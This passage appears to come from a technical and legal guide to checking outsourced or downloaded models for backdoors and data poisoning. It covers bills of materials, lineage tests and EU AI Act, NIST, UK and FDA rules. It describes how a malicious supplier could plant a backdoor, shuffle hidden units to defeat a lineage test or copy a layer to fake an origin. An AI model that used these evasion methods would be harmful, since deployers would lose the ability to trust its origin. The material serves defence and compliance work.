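Governments have begun to agree on what such a list should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary set of minimum elements in seven groups, including models, datasets and security properties. The elements for a model include its producer, hash, training properties and lineage, meaning any earlier model that the producer fine-tuned or distilled. They supplement the minimum elements for all software, which eighteen national agencies updated in July 2026 in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

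The G7 guidance distinguishes the producer, which made the model, from the author, which wrote the bill of materials. They can be different organisations, and the author signs the document. If an outside firm compiles the bill of materials from the producer's web page, the firm's signature shows that nobody has altered the document since it was signed, but not that the producer's claims were true.

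| Information | Where it goes in SPDX 3.0 | Where it goes in CycloneDX | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Integrity method | Component hashes | Everything, by hashing the file |
| Base model | "Descendant of" relationship | Pedigree, under ancestors | Often, with a lineage test |
| Training datasets | "Trained on" relationship, plus a dataset description | Model card, under datasets | That a named public dataset exists, but rarely that the trainer used it or used nothing else |
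| Training method | Hyperparameters and information about training | Formulation | Little without the training transcript |

The dataset entry matters most for backdoors, and it is among the hardest to check. A supplier that poisoned its data can truthfully name the public dataset it started from and leave out what it added.

### What public model pages leave out

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, measured how much of this information suppliers publish. They selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from 2.9 million on Hugging Face, a public repository. An open-source tool read each model's page, filled in a CycloneDX bill of materials and scored its completeness out of 100.

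The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7. These scores are generous, because every model got the full 20 points for required fields such as a serial number, which the tool can fill in by itself. Models averaged about 6 of the 30 points for datasets, limitations and similar matters.

| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to source code | 58.7% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
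| Hyperparameters | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

Nearly every record had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than placeholder text. A deployer that checks only whether a field is filled in would mistake placeholders for real information.

The tool probably caused some of the gaps. Seven fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 records. Model pages often have a section on intended use, so a count of zero suggests that the tool didn't look for it or couldn't read it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. The figure for datasets is more believable because it varies plausibly between models. Among models that cite a paper, 65% also name a dataset, compared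 with 35% of the rest.

Recording how a model is trained during training would avoid much of the work of reconstructing it later. AIBoMGen, one of the systems that Erfan and colleagues review, produces a signed bill of materials as training runs, with hashes of the data and details of the computing environment. The supplier has to set this up beforehand, so it can't help with models already online.

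### Comparing the weights of two models

A lineage test checks, without relying on the supplier's records, whether one model derives from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this using the weights of both models. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two models started training from separate random weights.

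The test uses the order of the hidden units, the neurons inside a layer. Their order is arbitrary, so nothing links unit 17 in one model to unit 17 in another that started separately. Fine-tuning adjusts each unit but leaves it in place, and a fine-tuned model's units therefore still line up with the original's. For each layer, the auditor pairs every unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the paired weights are as similar as possible overall. The auditor then calculates

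r = 1 − 6·Σ(π(i) − i)² ÷ (h·(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and π(i) is the position of unit i's partner. If every unit is paired with the one in its own position, r is 1. For unrelated models, it is close to 0.

The final step converts r into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the null hypothesis were true, and combines the p-values from all the layers. With five units, unrelated layers would match perfectly once in 120 tries on average. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a partial match is very strong evidence that the layers are related.

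Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models of the same architecture, which gave 69 related pairs and 141 unrelated ones. The p-values for the related pairs were negligible, and in the main tests they were too small for the computer to represent. One of the models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in its original training. The false-alarm rate is also known exactly. If the auditor rejects the null hypothesis at p-values below 1%, 1% of unrelated pairs will raise a false alarm. This holds as long as the developer of one of the two models trained it in a standard way, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the supplier of the other.

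A supplier can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test for layers with two weight matrices that must be shuffled the same way to preserve the output. This test matches the two models' hidden units twice, once using each matrix, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It has no proven false-alarm rate, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed as true p-values would be. It still detected the relationship when the researchers replaced individual layers and retrained them from scratch.

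A supplier might instead want to fake a respectable origin. Copying one layer from Llama 2 would produce a tiny p-value for that layer, and therefore a tiny combined p-value. A deployer that wants to confirm a claimed base model should therefore check each layer separately. The second test can do this, and Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers Meta kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it made a smaller model.

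The test can't distinguish a parent and its child from two models with a common ancestor. It also counts a model as independent if its trainer started from random weights and trained it to copy another model's outputs. Two models trained separately on the same poisoned dataset would also count as independent. A deployer therefore can't use this test alone to rule out a link to a known backdoored model.

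### Comparing only the outputs

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for models that can be accessed only through an interface. The auditor sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and a set of unrelated control models, then counts how often the next token from the parent and from each control matches the suspect's. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the parent matches the suspect no more often than that control does. The auditor concludes that the suspect derives from the parent only after rejecting all of these hypotheses, with a correction that keeps the overall chance of a false rejection at 5%.

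Suppose the suspect and its supposed parent agree on 40% of 3,000 prompts, and the closest control agrees on 34%. The p-value is about one in a million. If the control agreed on 39%, the p-value would be about 0.2 and the test would find no link.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections with a total of 483 derived models. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80% to 90% of the real links, and 90% to 95% of the links it reported were real. With more prompts, the test found more of the real links, but a larger share of its reports were wrong. In the larger collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of real links found from 56% to 77% and lowered the share of correct reports from 95% to 92%.

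This happens because the 5% limit applies to claims about similarity, and unrelated models can be similar if their developers used similar data. With enough prompts, the test detects that similarity too. Zhu and colleagues report that, by one measure of output, Code Llama differed more from Llama 2, from which it derives, than two unrelated models did. The choice of controls is therefore critical. With only four random controls, fewer than 10% of the reported links in the larger collection were real. The deployer usually has the easier task of checking the one parent that the supplier has named. In this setting, nearly all the reported links were real.

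Nikolić and colleagues assume that the supplier isn't trying to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026), a later test that needs only text from the suspect model, relaxes this assumption slightly by allowing the supplier to know how the method works in general, but not which prompts the auditor will send.

### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, test whether a suspect model derives from another model and compute exact p-values without the suspect's weights. Language models remember recent training examples slightly better than older ones, so the test statistic is the rank correlation between how well the suspect predicts each example and when the original model was trained on it. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the original's training order. If the original developer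 shuffled its data, any correlation in an unrelated model is due to chance.

The correlation is tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over many examples. For all but six of just over 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million. After another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, the correlation was still detectable with a p-value below one in 10,000, although the auditor had to run 256 million tokens through the model. The three models that came closest to escaping detection had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

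A test based on training order requires the original developer to disclose at least part of that order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. Few suppliers publish this, but those that do let outsiders check the dataset entry in a bill of materials. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that many researchers use, was trained on the version of its dataset that still contains duplicates. This contradicts the model's name and documentation, and a signed bill of materials would have repeated the error.

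### One download and three questions

Suppose an insurer downloads a language model that sorts claims letters. A small firm called Northfield has signed it and describes it as a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The insurer runs three checks:

- The signature is valid, so these are the files that Northfield signed.
- The lineage test gives a tiny p-value for every layer, so the weights share an origin with Llama 3.1 8B.
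- The model sorts 485 of 500 clean letters correctly, so the insurer can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar letters is below about 4.6%.

The table shows what the insurer would probably see if something had gone wrong.

| What happened | Signature | Lineage test | Clean-set test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder fine-tuned the model to add a backdoor and replaced the file on the download site | Fails | Passes | Passes |
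| Northfield started from a different base model | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Northfield fine-tuned the model badly | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Northfield planted a backdoor during fine-tuning | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the last case, the records become useful only after someone discovers the backdoor. The insurer can then use the hash to find every machine that runs the affected file. Northfield's other customers may have fine-tuned the model and renamed it, and a lineage test can help identify those copies.

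## What laws and standards require, and which evidence meets them

A deployer may also have to show its evidence to a regulator, a customer or a court. The most detailed binding rules are in the EU AI Act, which also covers firms outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. These include safety components of products that other EU laws regulate (Annex I) and systems for listed purposes, such as recruitment, policing and running critical infrastructure (Annex III). The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current wording.

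### When the customer is legally the provider

Under the Act, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal purposes. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name, including for their own use. A firm that hires a trainer and uses the resulting system under its own name is therefore both provider and deployer, and it has the provider's much heavier duties even if it did none of the technical work.

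Downloading a model usually has the same result. A model is only one part of an AI system, so a firm that builds a downloaded model into its own software has developed a system. The firm is merely a deployer if it buys a complete system that the vendor has put on the market under the vendor's name.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, even a firm that bought a complete system can become the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, or makes a "substantial modification" to one. A modification is substantial if the original provider's assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Repairing a suspected backdoor could qualify, because a repair can lower accuracy enough to make the figure in the vendor's instructions wrong. The firm should probably get the vendor to make or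 approve a repair before changing any weights itself.

When a firm takes over as provider, the original provider must give it technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

### Data, poisoning and documentation

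Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data of a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The provider's data practices must cover the data's origin, collection, labelling and cleaning. A photograph of a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is clearly an error, but it is less clear whether a clean-label poisoned example counts as one, because its label is correct. Article 10 deals with bias in some detail but doesn't mention deliberate tampering.

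The Act's definitions also affect how a firm can use its clean set. Training data are used to fit a model's weights, validation data to evaluate the model and tune its settings, and testing data to provide an "independent evaluation" before the system goes into use. Images that a firm uses to repair a model are therefore training data, and those it uses to choose between repaired versions are validation data. Neither can later count as testing data. Gu and colleagues call the images in the *BadNets* acceptance test a validation set, but under the Act they are testing data.

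That test otherwise fits the Act well. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, and the deployer that Gu and colleagues describe sets its accuracy target before seeing the model. Article 15 also requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

Article 15(5), as quoted by Osborne Clarke, requires a high-risk system to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit its weaknesses and change what it does or how well it works. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including data poisoning, which manipulates the training dataset, and model poisoning, which manipulates "pre-trained components used in training".

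It isn't obvious how this applies to a malicious trainer. The firm authorised the trainer to train the model but not to plant a backdoor, so the trainer probably counts as unauthorised when it plants one. A poisoned base model that the firm fine-tunes is a pre-trained component used in training. A finished model that the firm uses unchanged fits that description less well, but "model flaws", which is in the same list, could cover it. A cautious provider would treat all these cases as covered, since the harm is the same.

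Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. The provider must describe any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties and how it used, integrated or modified them. It must also describe where the data came from, how the data was labelled and which cybersecurity measures are in place, and include signed and dated test reports. The provider must have the documentation ready before the system goes into use and keep it for ten years. Small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified form.

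### What suppliers have to provide

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A firm that outsources training can use this agreement to obtain the training transcript, the right to repeat parts of the run, and the weights in a form it can scan. The AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, may publish voluntary template terms for such contracts.

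No agreement is necessary for tools or components published under a free and open-source licence, except general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, as most large language models can. A firm that downloads a free image classifier therefore has a provider's duties but no contractual right to information from the people who trained it.

Article 53 places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, and has applied since 2 August 2025. The developer must give firms that build on the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations, including the training data's type, origin and method of selection. It must also publish a summary of the training content. The developer of a free and open-source model with public weights must publish the summary but needn't provide the documentation, unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act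 calls systemic risk. Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement when a high-risk system uses such a model, though few developers are likely to sign one with every firm that downloads the model.

### Later dates and an unfinished cybersecurity standard

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amendments postponing the duties for high-risk systems took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late, according to the recitals of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

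Standards matter because the Act doesn't specify how much testing or checking is enough. If the Commission reviews a standard and cites it in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Using the standard is still voluntary.

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard with this status. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The presumption covers Article 17, which requires documented procedures for testing, data management and similar matters (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). Following EN 18286 does not give a firm a presumption that it meets the poisoning requirements in Article 15.

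CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are preparing a standard for those requirements, prEN 18282. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the public could comment on the draft until 15 July 2026. Following the draft doesn't give a presumption of conformity. Under a decision described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards can skip the final vote if this consultation goes well. In that case, CEN and CENELEC will address the comments only in the next version, so an objection to the poisoning rules might not affect the first one.

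CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026) has separate clauses on data poisoning and model poisoning, each divided into prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. It defines control as limiting the consequences of an attack, so requiring a person's approval before a system acts would count. Another clause covers tests of resistance to poisoning. A provider may replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. A firm that can't find enough honest training contractors for replicated training could probably use this exception. The draft also states that it gives no guarantee against all possible attacks.

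### Guidance from NIST, the UK and the FDA

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2 (2025), is voluntary guidance that gives security teams common terms for attacks and defences. It treats backdoor poisoning as a separate type of attack. It also reviews research on countermeasures, including Neural Cleanse, and describes their weaknesses, but doesn't set a pass mark for any of them.

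NIST's secure-development guidance, SP 800-218A (2024), is more practical. It recommends checking the integrity, origin and security of any model obtained from outside, scanning and testing it for malicious content before use, and recording which data have no known origin. NIST wrote it for generative AI and large foundation models, but the advice on acquired models also suits a small classifier. It too is voluntary, though a customer can make it binding by contract.

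The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) is voluntary, and so is the European standard based on it, ETSI EN 304 223. According to the code, developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires developers who follow it to document where they got public training data. They must also publish hashes of the model components they release. An organisation that uses a poorly documented model has to justify that choice in writing. This applies to many downloaded models, because most public model pages don't name a training dataset.

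In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Their manufacturers must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a software bill of materials and have processes that provide reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, lists data poisoning as a threat and recommends testing on data independent of the development data. FDA guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it will probably face questions when it applies for approval.

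| Text | Status | Names a detection or repair method? | Requires a clean set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10, 15 and 25 | Binding for high-risk systems from the new dates | No | Requires testing data for an independent evaluation, but no set kept from the trainer |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Binding for developers of general-purpose models | No | No |
| prEN 18282 | Draft; voluntary once final | Allows alternatives if the provider justifies them | Allows alternatives if the provider justifies them |
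| NIST AI 100-2 | Voluntary | Yes, as a review of research | No |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | Recommends scanning without prescribing a method | No |
| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | No | No |
| FDA, section 524B | Binding for connected devices | No | No |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Not binding | No | Recommends independent test data |

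None of the binding texts requires a particular scan, a particular repair or a clean set of a particular size. Keeping test images secret from the trainer is a voluntary precaution by the deployer. A firm could meet the usual standard of independent testing with a public test set that the trainer had also downloaded.

### Matching the evidence to the requirements

The table shows which requirements each kind of evidence helps to meet. "Who can check it" means people who could repeat the check without relying on the firm's word.

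| Evidence | Requirement | What it shows | Who can check it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-set test | AI Act Articles 9, 10 and 15 on testing, data and accuracy | The error rate on ordinary inputs, within a margin | Anyone with the model and the images | Triggered inputs |
| Backdoor search | Article 15(5), detection; NIST's advice to scan | One method did or didn't find a likely trigger | Anyone with the weights and the scan's settings | Triggers that the method misses, especially if the trainer expected it |
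| Repair | Article 15(5), resolution | The firm changed the model, at a measured cost in accuracy | Anyone with both versions and the test images | Whether there was a backdoor, and whether it is gone |
| Replicated or proved training | Article 15(5), prevention and detection; Annex IV on development methods | The checked steps match the agreed data and procedure | For repeated training, anyone with the data and transcript; for a zero-knowledge proof, anyone with the commitments | Steps that nobody checked, and poison in the agreed data |
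| Signed records | Annex IV; the UK code's hashes; the FDA's bill of materials | Who signed the files and what they claimed | Anyone with the signer's public key | Whether the claims are true |
| Contract terms | Article 25(4) | What the supplier promised and what access it must give | The parties, and an authority or court that obtains the contract | Whether the supplier kept its promises |

Requirements for documents are the easiest to meet, but documents are the weakest evidence about whether a model has a backdoor. A malicious trainer can sign the contract, fill in the bill of materials and name the right dataset just as an honest one would. Replicating the training, or proving that it was done as agreed, gives better evidence because a dishonest trainer might fail the check. Some of these checks add modestly to the training bill, while others require a proof that takes years, so whether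 a check is "appropriate" under Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act depends on the size of the model and the harm it could do.

A firm may also have to share its clean set with an authority that makes a reasoned request for the information it needs to assess a high-risk system. Article 21 requires the authority to keep that information confidential, so the firm can show its test images to the authority without giving them to the trainer.

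### An audit file for an outsourced classifier

Suppose a gas company wants a camera system to sort pictures of its valves into ten conditions, one of which is "leaking". The system shuts off the supply if it detects a leak. The company has 50,500 labelled pictures. It sends 50,000 to a contractor for training and keeps 500, 50 from each condition. It will start using the system in 2028.

This system is high-risk because it is meant to prevent danger in the gas supply, which the Act treats as critical infrastructure. The company had it developed and will use it under its own name, so it is the provider. For this category, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance without an outside body. People outside the company might not read the audit file until an authority requests it or something goes wrong.

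The company still has a copy of the 50,000 training images, so it can use those to search for a backdoor and keep the 500 for a single acceptance test. It decides not to repair the model. If it later does, it can use 2,500 of the training images, provided it saves the 500 for testing the final version.

With invented results, the audit file could make these claims:

- "Our staff photographed the valves at our own sites and labelled the pictures. The attached hash identifies the 50,000 images that we sent to the contractor."
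- "We set an accuracy target of 90% before the test. The delivered model classified 470 of the 500 held-back images correctly, including all 50 pictures of leaks. With 95% confidence, its error rate on similar pictures is below 8.1% overall and, considered separately, below 5.8% for leaks."
- "Neural Cleanse flagged none of the ten classes. In our own tests, it flagged all ten networks in which we had planted a small-patch backdoor, and two of ten clean networks."
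- "The contractor recorded the run in 50 segments of equal length and committed to the record. We then chose five segments at random and repeated them. The results matched within the tolerance we had set."
- "The contract specifies the data, their order, the code, the settings and the starting weights."

The file should state the limits of these results. The model made no errors on the pictures of leaks, but there were only 50 of them, so the figure for leaks is weaker than the overall one. All ten backdoors the company planted were detected, but the true miss rate for similar backdoors could still be as high as 26%, and the test doesn't cover other kinds. Repeating five of the 50 segments had a 10% chance of catching a contractor that tampered with only one.

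The evidence doesn't support these claims:

- "The model has no backdoor." The scan covered some kinds of trigger, and the company doesn't know how often it misses them.
- "The contractor trained the model only on our images." The company repeated a tenth of the run, and the contract is only a promise about the rest.
- "Fewer than 5% of triggered pictures would fool the model." Nobody can measure this without the trigger.
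- "The system is resilient against data poisoning." This is close to the wording of Article 15(5), but it describes a result that the company hasn't tested.

The company could replace the last claim with "We took the following measures against data poisoning" and list the measures and their limits. It still has to sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, but it can explain in the file what that declaration is based on.

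An authority might also ask why the company outsourced the work. Training a ten-class network on 50,000 small images takes far less computation than training a language model. If the company has the resources to train ten networks with planted backdoors, it can probably train the real one. Training it in-house would remove the contractor from the process, although the company would still have to trust its data and software.

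### What changes if the company downloads the model

If the company instead finds a ready-made valve classifier online and has only its own 500 pictures, it is still the provider, because it builds the model into a system and uses that system under its own name. But its audit file then contains much less evidence.

The company now has to use the 500 images for both the backdoor search and the acceptance test. If it keeps 250 for the test and the model classifies 235 correctly, accuracy is still 94%, but the upper bound on the error rate rises from 8.1% to 9.1%. If only 25 of the test images show leaks and the model classifies them all correctly, the company can conclude only that the model misses fewer than 11.3% of leaks. To get that bound below 1%, the model would have to classify about 300 pictures of leaks without an error. Leaks are rare, so the company might have to stage them.

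The scan is also harder to interpret because the company has no large training set for building comparable networks. It would have to measure the scan's miss rate on public images of something else. If the scan flags a class, the company has at most 250 images for a repair, and repairs usually reduce accuracy more when the clean set is smaller.

The first claim in the file becomes "The supplier states that it trained the model on the following data, and we haven't verified this." The company can describe its own testing data but relies on the supplier to show that the training data meet Article 10. It can't keep the claim about repeated training unless the supplier kept a transcript and will share it. The company can add a signature check and, if the supplier named a base model, a lineage test.

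How much the company can demand depends on how it got the model. If it bought the classifier, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement, and the company could make access to the training record a condition of purchase. If the supplier released it under a free and open-source licence, no agreement is necessary, and Article 53 doesn't help because a ten-class classifier isn't a general-purpose model. If the supplier refuses to describe its training data, the company may be unable to complete its own documentation. In that case, it should find another supplier or have a model trained on its own data.

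### Whether reasonable measures are enough

The text of the EU AI Act supports the view that the law requires reasonable, proportionate measures, and that a firm which takes them has done its duty. Lewis Silkin's *AI contracts* notes an element of proportionality in Article 15(5), which requires measures to suit the risks and circumstances. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and it allows some risk to remain if the provider judges it acceptable. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what counts as appropriate, state-of-the-art risk reduction, and criteria for adjusting controls to the level of risk.

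No available test can prove that a delivered model has no backdoor. If the law required such proof, firms in practice couldn't use outsourced or downloaded models in any high-risk system, including ones that make gas supplies or hospitals safer. Checking a supplier, scanning its model and limiting what the system can do all reduce the risk, but none of them removes it.

The opposing view is that an assurance nobody can test is worse than none. A hospital or a gas engineer who reads that a system is "resilient against data poisoning" will probably assume that someone measured this, and may drop other precautions. The statement isn't evidence if the firm would have written the same thing about a backdoored model. The Act also gives firms a reason to be careful, since a provider that gives misleading information to authorities who request it can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide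 turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small firms).

The disagreement comes partly from the wording of Article 15(5), which first requires a result (the system must be resilient) and then describes measures that should be appropriate. The reading that requires only proportionate measures is more convincing as law, because no firm can guarantee resilience. However, this reading justifies only claims about what the firm did. A scan can be a reasonable measure even if its miss rate is unknown, but claiming that the model is therefore safe would still be misleading.

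When a mistake could kill someone, a proportionate measure should also be one the firm can test. Article 15(4) mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. The gas company could install a pressure sensor that shuts off the supply when pressure drops, regardless of the classifier's output. The company can test the sensor by lowering the pressure and checking that the valve closes, without knowing whether the model has a backdoor or what the trigger is.
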